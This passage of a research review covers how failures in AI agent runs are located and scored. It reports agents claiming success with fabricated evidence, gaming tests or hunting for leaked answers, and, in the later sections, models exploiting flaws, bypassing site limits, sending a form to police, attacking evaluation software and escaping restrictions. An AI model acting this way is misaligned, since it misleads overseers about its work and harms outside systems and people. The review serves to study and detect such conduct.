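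TRAIL is also a weak test of false alarms, because all but four of its trajectories contain an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark in which 294 of the 600 SWE-bench trajectories are entirely correct. A judge that always reports an error will therefore be wrong on about half of the 600.

### When command-line runs go wrong

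*Failure as a Process*, the study of terminal agents by Zhao and colleagues, examines which error caused a run to fail and when, which a list of errors does not show. It covers runs from seven models, most of them from 2025, in three harnesses on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. About two thirds of the runs failed. The study excludes runs that timed out or crashed, so it misses some cases where an agent kept going when it should have stopped.

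Working independently from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, two annotators marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, led to the failure.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong.

In the run where the agent built a website in the wrong folder, these points were steps 2, 6 and 23. Across all failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first visible sign. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

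The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run is only one step, even though the medians for the two events are five steps apart. In 39 percent of failed runs there was no gap, while in 20 percent it was longer than ten steps. The reported delay of about ten steps before an error becomes visible is also a difference between medians, so it is not necessarily the typical delay within a run. It also excludes the 28 percent of failed runs in which no sign of the error appeared.

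In 58 percent of failed runs, the decisive error occurred because the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. A lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 33 percent, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest.

In one example, an agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission, when the message meant only that the program was missing. Its next command tried to create the folder and, only if that worked, to add a group of users with `sudo`. The same error appeared, so the folder must have been created. The agent nevertheless made another folder in its home directory and set the permissions there. Its check found no problem because it examined that folder instead of `/srv/shared`.

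By definition, no failed run recovered after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues call these errors "empirically" unrecoverable, meaning this agent did not recover, though another might have. Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28 percent, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result, and in 15 percent it kept repeating the same approach. In 26 percent, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence at some point, usually at or after lock-in.

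Agents that recovered from an error took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12. A harness could use this difference to decide when to interrupt a run, but it would first have to detect that something was wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run and judge whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but it caught only 18 percent of locked-in runs when given the task's name, and 29 percent when also given the requirements. It almost never raised the alarm before lock-in.

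### AgentRx and the critical failure step

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, use a related definition to choose one step from a run with many errors. Annotators first mark every failure, including those that the agent later overcomes. Among the failures that contributed to the bad outcome, they then look for the first one that the agent never overcame, and call it the critical failure step. The benchmark has 170 failed trajectories, mostly from customer service, cloud incidents and web research, with some from software development.

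One published trajectory comes from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. The task required information from a PDF of a research paper. Who&When, an earlier collection of labelled runs, had placed the decisive failure at step 3.

| Step | What happened | Did the run recover? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | WebSurfer, the browsing agent, could not get the documents | Yes |
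| 17 | WebSurfer again failed to download and search the PDF | Yes, the orchestrator switched to FileSurfer, an agent for handling files |
| 33 | FileSurfer downloaded the file but then tried to open a different, non-existent path | No |

Step 33 is the critical step under Barke and colleagues' definition. Labeling step 3 would lead a developer to fix the browser, while labeling step 33 would lead them to fix how the system keeps track of its files.

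Barke and colleagues overstate the effect of the error at step 33 when they write that it made recovery impossible. The file was on the disk, and an agent that listed the folder might have found it. As in *Failure as a Process*, the label shows only that this run did not recover. A stronger test would be to restart the system several times from just before step 33, with the correct path, and see how often it finished the task.

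Under this rule, the critical step also differs from the point of lock-in. In the website run, the critical step would be step 2, when the agent failed to enter the folder, because it never corrected that error. Lock-in came at step 6. A tool would need to act at step 2 to prevent the error, but would have until step 6 to rescue the run.

Sometimes the critical step reveals a flaw in the task. A third of the 39 failures from τ-bench are in the category "under-specified user intent". In one, the simulated customer wanted a black lamp, but the task did not specify which of several black lamps was correct, so the agent could not reliably have produced the expected database.

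Labelling all 170 trajectories took 62.5 hours, so Barke and colleagues tried to automate the work. Their system generates rules from the tool descriptions and the run itself, checks each step against them, and gives a judge the list of violations. With GPT-5, the list raised the share of critical steps that the judge located exactly from 30 to 43 percent on τ-bench, but only from 33 to 36 percent on Magentic-One. The cost rose from 5 to 18 cents per trajectory. Some real violations misled the judge because they happened after the critical failure.

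### Two taxonomies of coding failures

*Pairing Matters* and Wink, a system at Meta, both classify the failures of coding agents, but from different evidence. *Pairing Matters* uses 1,100 failed runs from 18 combinations of harness and model on SWE-bench Verified. Each run has a reference solution and a test result. Wink's categories come from the daily work of Meta's developers, whose agents have access to more than a thousand tools. To build these categories, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of trajectories that developers had marked "Dislike" and grouped the complaints. They then used language models to look for the same problems in about 43,000 trajectories and found at least one of them in 29 percent.

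| *Pairing Matters*: share of failed runs | Nanda and colleagues: share of all trajectories | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Loop without progress, or exhausted budget: 35% | Infinite loop: 5% | Closely, though an agent can exhaust its budget without repeating itself |
| Breakdown between model, tools and environment: 7% | Tool call failure: 14% | Partly, because the first must prevent a valid repair and can be the harness's fault |
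| Wrong or incomplete fix: 33% | Did not follow instructions: 16% | Only when the fix omits something the user asked for |
| Edited the wrong files: 12% | None | No match |
| Insufficient validation: 13% | None | No match |
| None | Unrequested changes: 7% | No match |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable. *Pairing Matters* gives each failed run exactly one label, while Wink's figures also cover successful work, and a trajectory can have several labels.

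The unmatched categories reflect what each group of researchers could observe. A reference solution makes it easy to check whether an agent edited the wrong files. Meta's developers had none for their daily work, but they could object when an agent changed something they had not asked it to touch. On SWE-bench, a patch with such a change can still pass every test, in which case it is not collected as a failure.

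The labelling rule in *Pairing Matters* also affects each failure type's share. Reviewers gave each failed run the first type that applied, in this order: breakdown, loop or budget, wrong files, insufficient validation, wrong fix. An agent that edited the wrong file and never tested its patch therefore counts only under wrong files, so the 13 percent for insufficient validation probably underestimates how often failing agents neglected to test.

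Neither taxonomy has a category for doing steps in the wrong order or for working with stale state. If an agent tested an old binary and changed correct code as a result, *Pairing Matters* would probably label the failure as wrong fix or insufficient validation. Wink might not label it at all, unless the agent got stuck in a loop.

Wink can also intervene during a run. Every few steps, a second model looks for misbehaviour and, if it finds any, sends the agent a correction. According to a model acting as judge, the agent recovered after a single correction in 91 percent of cases. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps, even if it never finished the task, and some agents would have recovered without help. In a randomised test on live work, the share of failed tool calls fell only from 5.29 to 5.07 percent, and developers had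 to step in 4.2 percent less often.

### How often annotators agree

If two people read the same trajectory and choose different steps, a model's low score may say little about the model. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In *Pairing Matters*, two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the failed runs separately. They agreed on 784 of 1,100, or 71 percent. The published kappa implies that, given how often each model used each label, they would have agreed on about 28 percent by chance:

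(0.713 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.282) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two reviewers, also settled their 316 disagreements, so the final labels may lean towards its original view.

Three other collections measured how well people agree on the step where a run went wrong. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators traced the causes of failure in coding runs backwards from the failed test. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro with customer-service runs from τ²-bench. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) covers multi-agent systems and also identifies which agent was responsible.

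| Source | Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, *Failure as a Process* | Two people per run, correcting a model's draft | Cause | 0.83 |
| | | Timing of the three points | At least 0.94 |
| Barke and colleagues | Three people, on 30 runs | Critical failure | 0.89 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Three people | Critical step, τ²-bench | 0.91 |
| | | Critical step, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.67 |
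| *CodeTracer* | Two people, on 15% of runs | Critical step | 0.73 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Three people | Responsible agent | 0.72 |
| | | Decisive step | 0.64 |
| *Pairing Matters* | Two models | Type of failure | 0.60 |

The figures use several variants of kappa and related measures, so small differences between them mean little. The timing figure from *Failure as a Process*, for instance, uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably increased their agreement.

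The table omits TRAIL and Wink because neither gives a comparable figure. In TRAIL, reviewers changed about 5 percent of the spans in 63 trajectories, or about 62 spans. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but most spans contain no error, so there was usually nothing to change. At TRAIL's usual error rates, those trajectories would contain roughly 360 spans with errors. If the reviewers mostly changed these, they revised about one in six. In Wink, Nanda and colleagues required their classifiers to be right in at least 80 percent of the cases they flagged, but do not report how many cases the classifiers missed or how often people agreed.

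People seem to find coding runs harder to label than customer-service runs. *TRAJDEBUG* attributes its lower figure for SWE-Bench Pro to longer trajectories with more code. Even that figure is too high, because it excludes the hardest cases. The published benchmark leaves out 24 of the original 110 coding runs, in which no two of the three annotators chose the same critical step. Those runs, about a fifth of the total, may have no single step that a judge could be expected to find.

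## Runs that pass by luck, by shortcut or with side effects

A run can pass every test and still contain a failure that developers would want to know about. The agent may have reached a working patch through trial and error, copied the answer, or changed something outside the task. The resolve rate counts these runs as successes, and studies that collect only failed runs leave them out.

### Passing by trial and error

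In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct patch comes from a disorderly process, which they call a Lucky Pass. They ran the OpenHands harness with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 47 had enough passing runs to compare with one another. Those 47 tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

The comparison has three steps:

1. A program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so reading a file counts as exploring before the agent has edited it and as checking afterwards.
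2. For each task, the program merges several passing runs into a map of known solutions, which branches wherever the runs took different routes.
3. It scores each run against a map built from other runs.

With every part on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is

q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10R

- C is how much of the closest known solution the run covers.
- H is how steadily the run moves from exploring to editing to checking, with deductions for backtracking and blind retries.
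- S is the share of the known solution's stages that appear in the run.
- W is how closely the sequence of stages matches.
- A is how far the run takes the same steps in roughly the same order.
- R is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

A passing run is Lucky if its total is below 47, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Ideal from 70. Suppose a passing run scores 30 each for C, H and A and 40 for W, and the agent explores and edits but doesn't check its work, so S is 67. The total is about 45, so the run is Lucky. If the agent had also run one test, with nothing else changed, S would be 100 and the total about 51, making the run Solid.

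Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal, 785 were Solid and 122, or 10.7 percent, were Lucky. The Lucky runs fall into five groups:

| Group | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | The agent made similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix passed because the tests had gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a short fix and never checked it |
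| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent took a different, legitimate approach |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The run was very long and unfocused |

The 15 runs with a legitimate approach are hardly lucky in the ordinary sense, and without them the rate is 9.4 percent. The incomplete fixes matter most to a user, because the code itself may be wrong. But a program sorted the runs into these groups using signals such as how much of the known solutions each run covered, so some fixes labeled incomplete may just be compact.

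The share of passes that were Lucky differs greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9 percent of its runs, and only 0.5 percent of those passes were Lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent of its runs, and 18.7 percent of those passes were Lucky. If Lucky Passes did not count, the gap between the two models would grow from about 11 points to 25. GPT-4.1 had the highest Lucky rate, 23.2 percent.

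The percentages depend on the cutoff, which is partly a convention. Sahoo and colleagues chose it to separate passing from failing runs on a related score and then applied it to this one. The maps are also built from passing runs, some of which may have been Lucky, so a bad habit that many agents share can look normal. In the C example, the agent that altered the wrapper edited and tested in an orderly sequence. AgentLens has no separate stage for building, and it might not penalise the missing rebuild if the other passing runs had skipped it too.

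The word "luck" also implies that the agent might fail if it tried again. Rerunning the same agents on the same tasks would show whether they fail more often after a Lucky Pass than after an Ideal one.

### Equal scores, different habits

A larger study confirms that agents with nearly the same success rate can work very differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. It identified 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and whose success rates differed by at most one percentage point. It compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring, how often the agent ran tests, and how often it repeated a failed action.

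Every pair differed on at least two measures, and 58 of the 60 differed on at least three. To check whether chance could explain this, Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated runs of the same agent into halves and compared them. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.8 percent of cases, so the differences between agents seem to reflect stable habits.

A different habit is not necessarily worse. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent inspected its changes after the last edit in 13 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and 67 percent at extra high. This takes extra steps but may catch a stray change. The study also suggests that AgentLens, which deducts points when a run is unlike other successful runs, could penalize an agent with unusual but sound habits on every task.

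These measurements are approximate. The labels from the program that sorted the actions matched those of a panel of six language models 82 percent of the time for action type, but only 69 percent of the time for how a file changed.

### Taking the answer instead of working it out

Some agents pass by finding an existing solution, or by satisfying the tests without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training often rewards models for passing tests. Unlike contamination, it happens during the run, so the trajectory may contain evidence of it.

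The independent testing company Artificial Analysis gives an otherwise passing attempt a score of zero after an integrity violation, according to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. For FrontierCode 2.0, it uses Cognition's rule-based scanner and a language model as judge to detect prohibited access to solution material. Its coding index also includes Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of technical questions, but not SWE-Bench Pro.

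If 60 of an agent's 100 attempts pass the tests but six of those 60 involved a violation, its score is 54 percent and its reward hacking rate is 6 percent. An attempt in which the agent looked for the solution, found nothing and failed does not count toward that rate, because it would have scored zero anyway.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined models' attempts to recover the answer in an environment designed to keep it from leaking. Nearly every model tried, searching the repository's history or elsewhere on the machine, mostly on the hardest problems. These attempts could not raise a score, but they used up steps. On a benchmark with a leak, the same behaviour could produce passes. Terminal-Bench's separate grading container would not prevent this kind of shortcut, because agents there can still search the web.

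Gui argues that models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The agents may instead have been searching everywhere for useful information, as developers do when they read a project's history to understand a bug. The instructions therefore need to specify which sources are off limits. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaned set of tasks, so readers could see how much a ranking depends on suspect passes.

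### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* measures shortcuts by giving agents tasks that they cannot pass honestly. In a simple example, the agent must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test expects the function to reject 7. A correct function fails the test, so any pass means the agent departed from the specification. The strictest instructions told agents to stop and explain the problem if the tests were wrong.

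The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. A language model altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded an altered test if either the original fix or the unchanged code passed it. GPT-5 passed these shares of the impossible tasks:

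| Source of tasks | One-off | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | 1% |

The two rows also differ in harness. Agents had several tools for the SWE-bench tasks but none for LiveCodeBench, so the type of problem may not explain the whole gap.

The instructions had a large effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5's pass rate was 92 percent with looser instructions and 1 percent with the strictest. The loosest version told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all tests, so an agent that passed was arguably obeying half of a contradictory request. The contradiction doesn't fully explain the high rate, which stayed above 85 percent when the instructions didn't ask the agent to pass the tests. The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's pass rate from 54 to 66 percent.

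The rate also depended on agents' access to the tests. By default, agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and didn't lower those scores as much, though other shortcuts remained.

These figures can't be used to estimate how many ordinary SWE-bench passes relied on shortcuts, because the official benchmark hides its tests, most of its tasks can be solved without a shortcut, and the models tested date from 2025. Automated detection was harder on realistic projects. Language models that monitored the runs caught 86 to 89 percent of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis may also miss some violations, although its judge looks for access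 to solutions rather than for code written around a test.

### Actions outside the task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real systems in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

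IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one form to a local police department, saying that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

A verifier that checks only the requested result could not detect such a message. Suppose the task was to collect public facts about a case in a file. One agent writes the file, and another writes an identical file and also sends the tip. Any rule that depends only on the file must give both runs the same score. Comparing the whole container before and after the run would not reveal the tip either, because the tip is on the police department's computers. The comparison also would not reveal that an agent had read data without permission, since reading may change nothing.

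Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites, but the evaluations can no longer test how Claude behaves on them. Simulated websites could partly replace live ones if their forms and restrictions were realistic enough.

### Testing whether an agent stays within its scope

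OpenAI built a test that measures whether a model goes out of scope by attacking the software that runs its evaluation. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which a model attacks an assigned target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI placed a second piece of text in the evaluation software, outside the assigned target, and recorded whether the model attacked that software. A verifier that checked only the assigned problem would give a zero to any model that failed it, whether or not the model had also attacked the evaluation software.

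OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and the effort setting may explain the difference between the two figures. GPT-6 Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 percent of runs, but when it failed, it did not turn to the easier, forbidden target.

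The zero applies to two planted services in unusually difficult security problems, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result does not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Another test in the system card used office work and began after the agent had run into a restriction, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs more permissions than they needed.

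A newer model can overreach more than its predecessor. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

### What logs and scope checks would add

To detect overreach more generally, a benchmark needs a log of the agent's actions and a rule about which ones the task permits. If L is the set of logged actions and P the set of permitted ones, a run would pass only if

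the result is correct and L ⊆ P

Gaia2 already does something similar by failing runs that make an extra write, but coding agents need a looser rule. That rule could allow any edit inside the repository and any download from a package registry, but forbid submitting web forms or changing another user's files. The harness should store the log where the agent cannot edit it. It should also record the final address of each web request, because a shortened link hides its destination.

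Someone also has to search the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

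A log search happens after the run, too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that works during the run. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A benchmark with such a check would also need a rule for scoring blocked runs. Counting them as ordinary failures would mix overreach with bad code, so the benchmark could report them as a separate rate, as Artificial Analysis does for reward hacking.
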